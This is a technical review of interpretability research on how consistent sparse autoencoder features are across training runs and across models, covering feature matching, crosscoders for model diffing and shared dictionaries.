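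To test completeness, they used the insertion experiments that had led them to the 0.7 cutoff. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so it had missed information that the model contained. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

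Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" expressed each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The parts resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2. Given a set of parts, a language model picked the latent they described from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

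The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that its parts leave out. Even so, the experiments are evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE will find a single correct list of features. A larger dictionary finds features that a smaller one misses, but it also combines features that the smaller one keeps apart. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Biologists face a similar choice when they set the resolution of their clustering, but they can check the types against the cells' shapes and connections.

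### One decomposition among many, or a fault to repair?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and that researchers shouldn't treat it as the list of features the model truly uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximation and to report how stable they are across seeds.

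Braun and colleagues' other experiments support this view. They trained some SAEs only to preserve the model's output when their reconstruction replaced the activations. These SAEs learned quite different latents from different seeds, so many dictionaries can produce nearly the same output. The latents became consistent again when the training also penalized errors in the activations of later layers. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar result in networks that solve physical equations. Latents from SAEs with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured localisation of causal effects stayed stable even when the researchers retrained the networks themselves.

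Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have given up too early. If latents change with every run, someone has to interpret each new dictionary from scratch, and any circuit built from the latents is hard to confirm. Consistent latents would let researchers reuse and refine earlier descriptions. Song and colleagues therefore want every SAE study to report a consistency score. Theirs is the average cosine, ignoring its sign, under the best one-to-one matching:

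consistency = (1/n) Σⱼ |cos(dⱼ, d′ⱼ)|

Here n is the number of latents, and d′ⱼ is the decoder direction matched to dⱼ. A TopK SAE with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored 0.80. This is an average cosine, not the share of latents that matched. For example, the score would be 0.80 if 70% of the latents had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest 0.40. The researchers chose the settings that gave each type of SAE its highest score, so a typical SAE may score lower.

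Latents that matched more closely also had more similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of each matched pair's descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, about 83% of the total, averaged 8.28, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.71.

Song and colleagues ranked TopK SAEs above ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many latents that were almost never active, which lowered its average.

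### When two dictionaries should agree

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for optimism. They adapt a theorem that, unlike the guarantees from compressed sensing, covers unknown feature directions. It requires a dictionary A to meet the spark condition:

if A f = A f′, then f = f′

for any two lists f and f′ with at most k active entries. In other words, two different sparse lists never produce the same activations. The theorem says that a suitable set of k × C(d, k)² examples is then enough to fix the dictionary, where d is the number of latents and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. Any two dictionaries that meet the condition and reproduce these examples exactly, with at most k active latents each time, must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents.

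The number of examples the theorem requires grows extremely fast, reaching about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ for 16,384 latents with only two active at a time. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples may be enough in practice. In a test with 16 artificial features, three active at a time, the theorem requires 940,800 examples, but TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.97 from 50,000. Real SAEs also never reproduce the activations exactly. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that SAEs trained on a real model will agree, though it does show that superposition doesn't make disagreement inevitable.

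Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result that helps to separate the two readings. SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents if they share a training objective, have enough data and come close to the best possible solution, and if that solution is unique. If dictionaries still disagree after plenty of training on the same data, either training stopped at an inferior solution or several solutions are equally good. Better training could fix the first problem, but the second would remain until someone changed the objective. Paulo and Belrose blame the many local optima in SAE training, which fits the first explanation, while Gerasimov and colleagues' example of features in a plane fits the second.

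### What the repairs achieved

Thomas Fel and others proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025. These tie each decoder direction to averages of real activations, which should prevent the directions from drifting to arbitrary places. The directions start from the centres of clusters that the k-means algorithm finds in the activations. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) tested whether the constraint or the starting point was responsible for the improvement. It gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting directions in every run, with no archetypal constraint:

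| SAE | DINOv2: instability | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: instability | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, same start each time | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was the most stable of the three, and it explained more variance than the archetypal SAE. The archetypal constraint itself reduced both stability and explained variance. Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstructions from archetypal SAEs on text.

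Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead change the relation between encoder and decoder. Suppose that an activation is s times a latent's decoder direction d, and that w is the latent's encoder row. Ignoring biases, the latent's strength is s(w·d), so it adds s(w·d)d to the reconstruction. This is correct only if w·d = 1. In ordinary SAEs, many latents have a value near zero. Aligned training learns a free vector a and calculates the encoder row from it:

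w = a + [(1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²] d

Multiplying both sides by d shows that w·d is now always 1. On Gemma 2 2B, the method made the latents of separately seeded SAEs more similar throughout training. In ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, it also cut the share that never activate from about 20% to almost none and improved reconstruction. Some of the gain in consistency may come from having fewer inactive latents, because inactive latents are unlikely to end up with the same direction in two runs. Still, the method makes SAEs more alike without giving them the same starting point or worsening reconstruction, which is better evidence of a real improvement than the archetypal results. Brzozowski and Chung have tested it on only two language models.

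Gerasimov and colleagues trained several SAEs in the usual way, pooled their decoder directions, dropped near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining direction recurred. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent directions and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Its descriptions scored slightly better (0.850 compared with 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept.

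This method requires training several SAEs to produce one, and the resulting latents are stable because they were selected for stability. The final training also made some of the latents less stable again. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help with reconstruction. They also tried giving more weight to reconstruction errors along low-variance directions, which reduced instability but made overall reconstruction much worse.

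### Does greater consistency mean greater truth?

Agreement between runs is evidence about the model only if the runs could have disagreed. SAEs that start from the same directions may end up alike just because of that, whether or not the directions match the model's features. A shared starting point can still help laboratories refer to the same latents, but the resulting agreement shouldn't increase anyone's confidence that the latents are correct.

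Retraining from different random seeds doesn't remove biases that all the runs share. For example, a sparsity penalty favours a single "blue square" latent over separate ones for colour and shape, so the combined latent could return in every run even if the model represents the two properties separately. ReLU SAEs may also agree across runs partly because they leave out more of what is hard to represent.

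SAEs can also find the right features and still differ from run to run. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. The average cosine with the true features was 0.95, but the average between runs was 0.77. The first average includes only the best match for each true feature, while the second includes all 160 latents, so the extra latents may explain the whole gap.

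Rare features are another reason not to treat unstable latents as false. In Song and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-160M, the average cosine between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE missed most of the rare features in their artificial data, even though the data certainly contained them. Keeping only the latents that recur would therefore favour common features over rare ones.

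Consistency is still a useful check, because interpretability alone is a weak one. Latents can have convincing descriptions even if they appear in only one run or come from an SAE trained on a network with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found that few latents were stable in the random-weight case. A latent that reappears when the SAE is retrained from many independent starts, and whose removal harms the model's predictions, is a much better candidate to look for in a second model.

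## Do separately trained models have matching features?

To match features across different models, researchers run the same text or images through both and pair units that are active in the same places. They can't match features by comparing the SAEs' decoder directions. Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512 numbers and Pythia-160M's has 768, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Even when two models have the same width, nothing in training makes the fifth number mean the same thing in both.

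Two models' tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, may split the same word differently, and then the models' lists of activations don't line up. The simplest solution is to compare only models with the same tokeniser. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, instead cut the text only where both tokenisers do. If one tokeniser produces "match|ing| cells" and the other produces "matching| ce|lls", the shared pieces are "matching" and " cells", and a neuron's activation on each piece is its average over the tokens in that piece. For images, they resize one model's grid of image patches to fit the other's.

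The models may also have different numbers of layers. Some researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, while others search all the layers of the other model for each unit's best match. The second method gives each unit more candidates, so its best match will tend to look better by chance.

### Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Mamba keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, which it updates with each token, and it has no attention heads. Both models had the same tokeniser and collection of training text.

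The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 blocks and each of Mamba's 24. They ran 1 million tokens through both models and scored each Pythia latent by its highest correlation with any Mamba latent from any layer.

They then repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model, trained from another seed, and with new SAEs on the original Pythia:

| Compared with the original Pythia and its SAEs | Average best correlation |
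|---|---|
| Same model, new SAEs | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a latent in Mamba. The two models' neurons showed almost no similarity. More than 60% of Pythia's latents scored about the same against Mamba as against the second Pythia, so for most latents, changing the architecture had little more effect than changing the seed.

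The matching rule is loose, though. It could match each latent to any of 589,824 candidates in Mamba, and it could match several latents to the same one. The second Pythia had only half as many candidates, which may have helped Mamba come so close. Wang and colleagues also did not run the comparison on untrained models, which would have shown how much of the agreement comes from the text alone.

The correlation depends on what a latent represents. Latents that GPT-4o rated as simpler matched better. Those with a correlation near 1 typically responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Latents for broader themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents can represent the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples, so a score in this range doesn't necessarily mean the match is wrong. Most latents that scored below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

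Matches also tended to lie at the same relative depth. For example, a latent in Pythia's layer 4 was most likely to match one around Mamba's layer 8. Scores were higher when matching started from Mamba's latents than from Pythia's, because a larger share of Mamba's latents are simple. The researchers got similar but slightly lower scores with RWKV, a third architecture.

The researchers also studied how Mamba does the job of a transformer's induction heads, which predict B when A reappears after an earlier A B. They replaced the state of one Mamba layer with its state from a text that had a different token in place of B. Doing this in layer 17 lowered the model's score for B by 8 to 10 points, far more than in any other layer. They traced the information back to a step that mixes neighbouring tokens. This step combines A and B and stores the result at the token after B. Mamba therefore follows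 much the same procedure as a transformer, although it has no attention heads. Because the experiment replaced states rather than latents, it doesn't show that matched latents have the same function.

### Why similar geometry is a weaker result

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether latents relate to one another in similar ways in different models. For example, if the directions for "rage" and "fury" are close together in one model, they should also be close together in the other. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*.

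The researchers paired each latent in one model with the most correlated latent in the other. They then discarded pairs that responded to punctuation or blank space, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remained. They put the remaining decoder directions in two tables, one per model, with paired latents in the same row, and compared the tables with SVCCA and RSA. These scores normally compare activations on the same inputs, but here each row is a latent. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs.

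For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 with the correct pairs and 0.009 with shuffled ones. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer of each model did no better than chance. The researchers also tested groups of latents that respond to related words. These are the SVCCA scores for a middle layer of each model:

| Group | Pythia 70M and 160M | Shuffled | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | Shuffled |
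|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for countries in Gemma, where the group had only 21 latents.

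A score of this kind can be high even when the individual pairs are wrong. Lan and colleagues cite evidence that several language models arrange the months in a circle. Suppose two models space the twelve months evenly, and a researcher wrongly pairs January in one model with February in the other, February with March, and so on. The distances between months are the same in both tables, so the RSA score is perfect. Rotating the circle by one month turns one table into the other, so the SVCCA score is also perfect, even though all twelve pairs are wrong. Hahn and colleagues had a similar problem with the retina, where a biologically implausible set of four mouse cell types best fitted the geometry of the four primate types.

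In practice, pairing by activation makes such a mistake unlikely. But then the activations identify the latents, and the geometry only adds that the pairs have similar relations to one another. Pairs with correlated activations don't always have similar relations. Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs with an average correlation of 0.6 could have an SVCCA of only 0.03. The scores also describe only the minority of pairs that survived the filtering. RSA, which allows less distortion than SVCCA, was 0.195 for the two Gemma 2 layers, far above the score for shuffled pairs but still low.

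Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a copy with mostly random weights. The scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs remained after filtering. This shows that the trained model's dictionary differs from the random model's. To measure how much agreement comes from the text alone, they would have needed to compare two random models.

### Does the mismatch come from the model or the autoencoder?

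*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for accidents in CLIP, an image model trained on pictures with captions. It responds to crashed planes, cartoons of crashes and photographs of car crashes. No single latent for DINOv2, which learned from images alone, covered all of these. Its latents picked out visual details such as crumpled metal. The paper suggests that captions teach CLIP to group images that look different but have the same meaning. That is plausible, but DINOv2 might also represent accidents in a way that its SAE missed. Similarly, *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a jointly trained dictionary with latents for perspective and depth that were active only for DINOv2, but the other models might represent these in a way that the dictionary missed.

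Retraining the SAE on the same model, as Wang and colleagues did, is one way to separate the two causes. When only the SAE changed, their average correlation was 0.19 short of a perfect score. A new model seed widened that gap by 0.05, and switching to Mamba widened it by another 0.02. Most of the mismatch would therefore have appeared even if the two models had been identical.

This baseline has to use the same kind of SAE as the main comparison, because similarity scores depend on dictionary size and training. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents had a match after retraining with a dictionary of 512 latents, but only 54.5% did with 32,768. Two models could appear less alike just because a researcher chose a larger dictionary. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seds on Pythia-70M, using only 100 million tokens, the average SVCCA for the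 same layer was 0.376, lower than for many pairs of different models with better SAEs.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, applied this kind of check to 162 image models. Instead of an SAE, they used a table S of how similar each model's activations were for every pair of 22,248 photographs. They approximated it as

S ≈ WWᵀ

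where W has a row for each photograph and 50 columns, with no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, such as one with high values for photographs of animals. Since the rows stand for the same photographs in every model, the researchers could compare the columns directly. They matched them one to one, measured the squared cosine, corrected it for chance and averaged it over all the other models.

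The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54. Repeated decompositions of the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so the best agreement between models was only 64% of the agreement expected from the method. Much of the mismatch comes from differences between the models, unlike in the comparison of Pythia and Mamba. The 162 models differ far more in design and training data than Wang and colleagues' models did, and one-to-one matching is stricter than matching each latent to the most similar one in the other model.

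People found no common theme in the highest-scoring photographs for 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. The shared dimensions mostly represented kinds of objects, but they were no more important for reconstructing the similarity table than dimensions specific to one model. In contrast, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that recurred across retrained SAEs were more important than those that did not. A catalogue of shared dimensions would therefore be easier to read than a full description of each model, but it would leave out much of what distinguishes one model from another.

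### Carrying one dictionary into a second model

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, avoided training a second SAE altogether. They learned a linear map from a small model's activations to those of a larger one,

h_large ≈ P h_small + b

and another map in the opposite direction. To use the small model's SAE on the larger model, they map the large model's activations down, apply the SAE and map the result back up. The combination is itself an SAE for the larger model, in which each decoder direction d has become Pd. No second SAE seed can cause a mismatch, although errors in the maps can.

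The researchers tested pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. The transferred SAEs reconstructed activations worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, partly because a small model's directions can't span the larger model's activation space. But in the Pythia pair, training that started from the transferred SAEs reached high accuracy with 30% to 50% less computation.

To distinguish structural latents from content latents, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. A structural latent, such as one for the last comma in a list, stays active when a list of fruit becomes a list of pets, but a content latent, such as one for food, does not. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently between the GPT-2 models, while content latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

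The researchers also tested whether directions kept their effects after being transferred. One latent in GPT2-small makes a later attention head attend to the start of the text, which in effect switches the head off. After the transfer, it did the same to a head in GPT2-medium, but it also had the opposite effect elsewhere in that model. In Gemma 2, they took the difference between average activations on English text and on text in another language. Adding this direction to a model made it answer in that language. Directions transferred from the other Gemma model worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

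These experiments test function more directly than correlations do, but they covered only pairs of models from the same family with the same tokeniser. Successful transfer of a direction shows that the second model can respond to it, but not that an SAE trained on that model would have found it.

### Rosetta Neurons

Researchers can also match single neurons, without using SAEs. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) compared five models that analyse images and three that generate them, with differing architectures and training. They had a generator produce images, showed these to the other models and correlated the neurons' activations across all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five nearest neighbours. For a set of images, this typically left about 50 concepts, including heads, hands, outlines and the colour red.

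The researchers counted neurons in several models as a match if each one matched the same neuron in the generator. These neurons may not match each other, because two neurons that each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third can still be uncorrelated. The researchers also warn about misleading correlations, such as a "tongue" neuron that was active where a dog's tongue would normally be, even though the dog's mouth was closed. However, they were able to edit images by choosing new activations for some of the matched neurons and searching for a generator input that would produce them. In this way they emptied a glass of beer and removed food from a plate.

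The 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues extended the method to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. It kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's single nearest neighbour. The number of matches R grew with the number of neurons N as

R = cN^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls to 40% of what it was. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. When the researchers scrambled the order of one trained model's inputs, only 20 to 100 matches remained.

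To explain the trend, they assume that a feature's importance falls with its rank r as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. A network has a limited budget for giving features clean neurons of their own, and each improvement to a feature is worth less than the one before. The best allocation gives feature r a cleanness of

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and nothing beyond it. If r₀ is 100 and β is 2, feature 10 gets 99, feature 50 gets 3 and feature 100 gets 0. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the network, so a shrinking share of neurons is clean enough to match. The measured values of α correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2, but the researchers did not measure feature importance independently.

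The theory also predicts that matched neurons become more selective in larger models while the rest still respond to a mix of things, and the researchers found this in both language and image models. In one test, a matched neuron from Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages almost perfectly, while an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript did little better than random selection. This example can't establish the prediction because it compares only one neuron of each kind.

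### Do common features account for most matches?

Two networks have more chances to learn a feature that is active on many inputs, and two SAEs have more chances to find it. Song and colleagues found that common latents recur more reliably when an SAE is retrained. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern across models, where the directions for more widely used languages transferred better. Wang and colleagues' best matches across models were mostly latents for single tokens, but these simple latents aren't always common, because some tokens are rare.

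Other results suggest that common features are only part of the explanation. Dravid and colleagues compared the kinds of text that activate matched neurons most strongly with the amount of each kind in the data. As the Pythia models grew, code and mathematics became more overrepresented among the activating texts, and general prose became less so. Lan and colleagues found that latents for very common tokens can lower a similarity score. When they compared two SAEs trained on a tiny model of children's stories, removing the latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing those for seven other randomly chosen tokens made no difference. They suggest that a latent active on a punctuation mark may represent the words before it, so two such latents can seem to match when their meanings differ.

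None of these studies reports how the share of features that match across models varies with how often the features are active. Rare latents are also hard to score. If two latents are each active on only one token in a sample of a million, their correlation is 1 if it is the same token and almost 0 if it is not. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, some pairs will score 1 by coincidence. Lan and colleagues used only 22,500 tokens for most of their Gemma comparisons, so a latent active on one token in 10,000 would have been active on about two of them.

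A fair test would require a minimum number of activations per latent and group the latents by how often they activate. It would also need the same breakdown for SAEs retrained on a single model. Otherwise, a low match rate for rare features could just mean the SAEs failed to learn them.

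## Can one shared dictionary give several models the same features?

Researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once instead of matching latents after training. Each latent then has a decoder direction for every model, so latent 500 in one model corresponds to latent 500 in the others by design. Hahn and colleagues similarly clustered cells from many species together, but they could check the resulting orthotypes against the clusters they had already found in each species. A shared dictionary is trained without first finding features in each model separately, so researchers need other evidence that a latent represents the same thing in each model.

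### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers or models together. When models A and B receive the same input, it calculates

z = ReLU(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A z + b_A

ĥ_B = D_B z + b_B

Both models contribute to a single list of latent activations, z, but each has its own encoder weights and decoder, so the models can have different widths. Training minimises

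‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

where uⱼ and vⱼ are latent j's decoder directions in A and B. These directions can have any length. If a latent helps to reconstruct only B, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking uⱼ to zero. Researchers therefore use the lengths to decide whether a latent is shared:

relative norm = ½ [1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖uⱼ‖, ‖vⱼ‖)]

A latent scores 0.5 if uⱼ and vⱼ have equal lengths, and 0.95 if uⱼ has length 0.1 and vⱼ has length 1. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, count latents that score between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, below 0.1 as specific to A, and above 0.9 as specific to B.

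Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned (trained further) to make it. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, together about 1% of the total, but the researchers couldn't readily interpret most of these.

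### Latents wrongly labelled as specific to one model

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. The first affects features that are weaker in one model than in the other. Suppose that a feature contributes an amount a to a model's activations on some input, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount s. The error is (a − s)² and the penalty is λs, so the best choice is

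s = a − λ/2, or zero if a is at most λ/2

If λ = 1 and a feature contributes 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the shared dictionary assigns it 2.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. Its relative norm is then 1, even though both models have the feature.

The crosscoder can also use separate latents for the same feature in the two models. One shared latent with activation z and directions of length 1 in both models adds 2λz to the penalty. Two latents with the same activation z, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, also add 2λz in total. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent, and one shared feature can appear as two model-specific features.

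To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each latent that seemed specific to the chat model and found the multiple of its contribution that best fitted the base model's activations. They then divided this by the best-fitting multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is largely absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both. They calculated the ratio separately for what the crosscoder had reconstructed and what it had missed, which let them distinguish the two kinds of error.

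In a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 latents appeared specific to the chat model, but most failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder made far fewer such errors. It limits the number of active latents and doesn't penalize their lengths, so using two latents for one feature counts twice toward the limit.

The researchers also tested whether the specific latents explain how the chat model differs. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, a high relative norm gave no such advantage.

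Even a latent correctly labelled as specific to one model may not be a new feature. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that became active on different inputs.

### Reserving latents for each model

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss features that only one model has. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Suppose that a latent reduces a model's error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3. The net gain is 2 if it does this in one model and 4 if it does it in both. When there are too few latents for all the features, training will therefore favour shared features. A latent specific to one model has to represent more to be learned, which may be why such latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated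 things.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some latents for each model. A reserved latent contributes to only one model's reconstruction, so it doesn't have to compete with latents that help reconstruct both. They first tested the method on artificial activations with 2,048 known features, 102 of them present in only one of two simulated models. The method found more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small. However, it also wrongly reserved more latents for features that both models had or for no real feature.

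The researchers then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering a model by adding such a latent's direction to its activations changed its answers accordingly. An ordinary crosscoder found only one, less specific version of the Communist Party latent and no latent for American exceptionalism.

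The design assigns each reserved latent to one model, but the other model might still have the same feature. To check for this, Jiralerspong and Bricken carried each latent's direction into the other model with a linear map, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Reserved latents had dissimilar effects more often than the most model-specific latents of an ordinary crosscoder did. This supports the method, although a poor linear map could also make the effects differ.

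### Decoder directions in separate activation spaces

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They trained both from scratch on the same billion tokens. With a standard crosscoder, many latents were classified as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. They concluded that this method overestimated how much the models share.

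That conclusion doesn't follow from the cosines, because the two models' axes need not correspond. If we rotate model B's layer and the crosscoder's weights for B together, the latents' activations and the lengths of their decoder directions stay the same, but the cosine between uⱼ and vⱼ can take almost any value. We should therefore expect a cosine near zero for the same feature in two separately trained models.

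Chaudhari and colleagues then used a method from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that forces a set of shared latents to have the same direction in both models. The new crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance. It labelled 18,940 latents as shared, 3,226 as specific to the ordinary model and 910 as specific to the mixture of experts. Only the latents with forced directions had cosines near 1, as the method requires. Some of the other shared latents had a cosine near −1.

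The forced latents might explain these exactly opposite directions, which chance can't. If a feature has direction a in one model and b in the other, a forced latent could add (a + b)/2 to both models, and an ordinary latent could add (a − b)/2 to the first and (b − a)/2 to the second, which together produce exactly a and b. The ordinary latent's two directions then have a cosine of −1. Because they are equally long, the latent counts as shared, although it only corrects the forced one.

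Cosines are more informative for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so both models start with the same axes. Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all shared latents had closely aligned directions in Claude and its base model, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret such latents as "same features, used differently". A low cosine shows that a feature's direction has changed, but researchers would have to intervene on the latent to find out whether the model uses the feature differently.

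Researchers can compare separately trained models by the angles between latents within each model, as Lan and colleagues did. Rotating a model does not change these angles.

### Does joint training find matches or create them?

A crosscoder computes its latents from both models' activations combined. Whether a latent is active could therefore depend entirely on model A, while B's decoder is only fitted to what B's activations tend to look like on the same inputs. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports a similar problem in crosscoders trained on several layers of one model. Most latents had substantial decoder directions in many layers, but only one or two layers determined when a typical latent was active. So equal decoder lengths don't prove that a feature is equally present in both models.

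The method in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* makes each model produce the latent activations by itself. At each training step, it picks one model i at random, encodes that model's activations and uses the result to reconstruct the activations of every model:

z = TopK(W_i(h_i − b_i))

loss = Σⱼ ‖h_j − D_j z‖

This is a stronger requirement than a crosscoder's, because one model's activations must contain enough information to reconstruct the others'. The researchers trained the dictionary on the final layers of three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. They found shared latents for colours, curves, animal haunches and the faces of crowds. For a given latent, they also generated one image per model that activated it as strongly as possible. Researchers can compare these images to check whether the models respond to the same thing, without relying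 on photographs in which several features occur together.

Latents shared by more of the models also tended to be more important. Mahner and colleagues found no such relation when they matched dimensions after training. Joint training may produce the relation, because a latent that helps to reconstruct three models reduces three errors. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* also reports shared latents that were absent from separately trained SAEs. Those SAEs may have missed real features, or joint training may have produced a description of the activations that happens to suit all three models.

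An encoder can also pick up information that a model contains but never uses. Joint training can therefore show that the models contain the same information, but not that they use it in the same way.

### One adapter per model

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, align the models before finding features. They map every model's activations into a common 3,072-dimensional space, then train a single SAE there. Each model has one linear adapter into the common space and another back out, with small networks in between that all the models share. The adapters learn to reconstruct each model's own activations and those of the other models. A contrastive loss also pulls together the points that different models produce for the same text and pushes apart those for different texts.

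The researchers trained this system on versions of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then trained an SAE with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, without labels showing which model each activation came from. To compare two models, they gave both the same new text and divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in at least one. For the six pairs of models, this overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61, compared with about 0.001 for random sets. At an overlap of 0.6, two models share 24 of their 32 active latents.

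Kim and colleagues then froze everything and added a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model by training only its two adapters. Its overlap with the original four was between 0.60 and 0.61, so adding a model later didn't reduce the overlap. But OLMo's adapter had learned to place each text where the other four models placed it on average. The result shows that a simple adapter can learn this placement and apply it to new text, but not that OLMo would have arrived at the same latents by itself.

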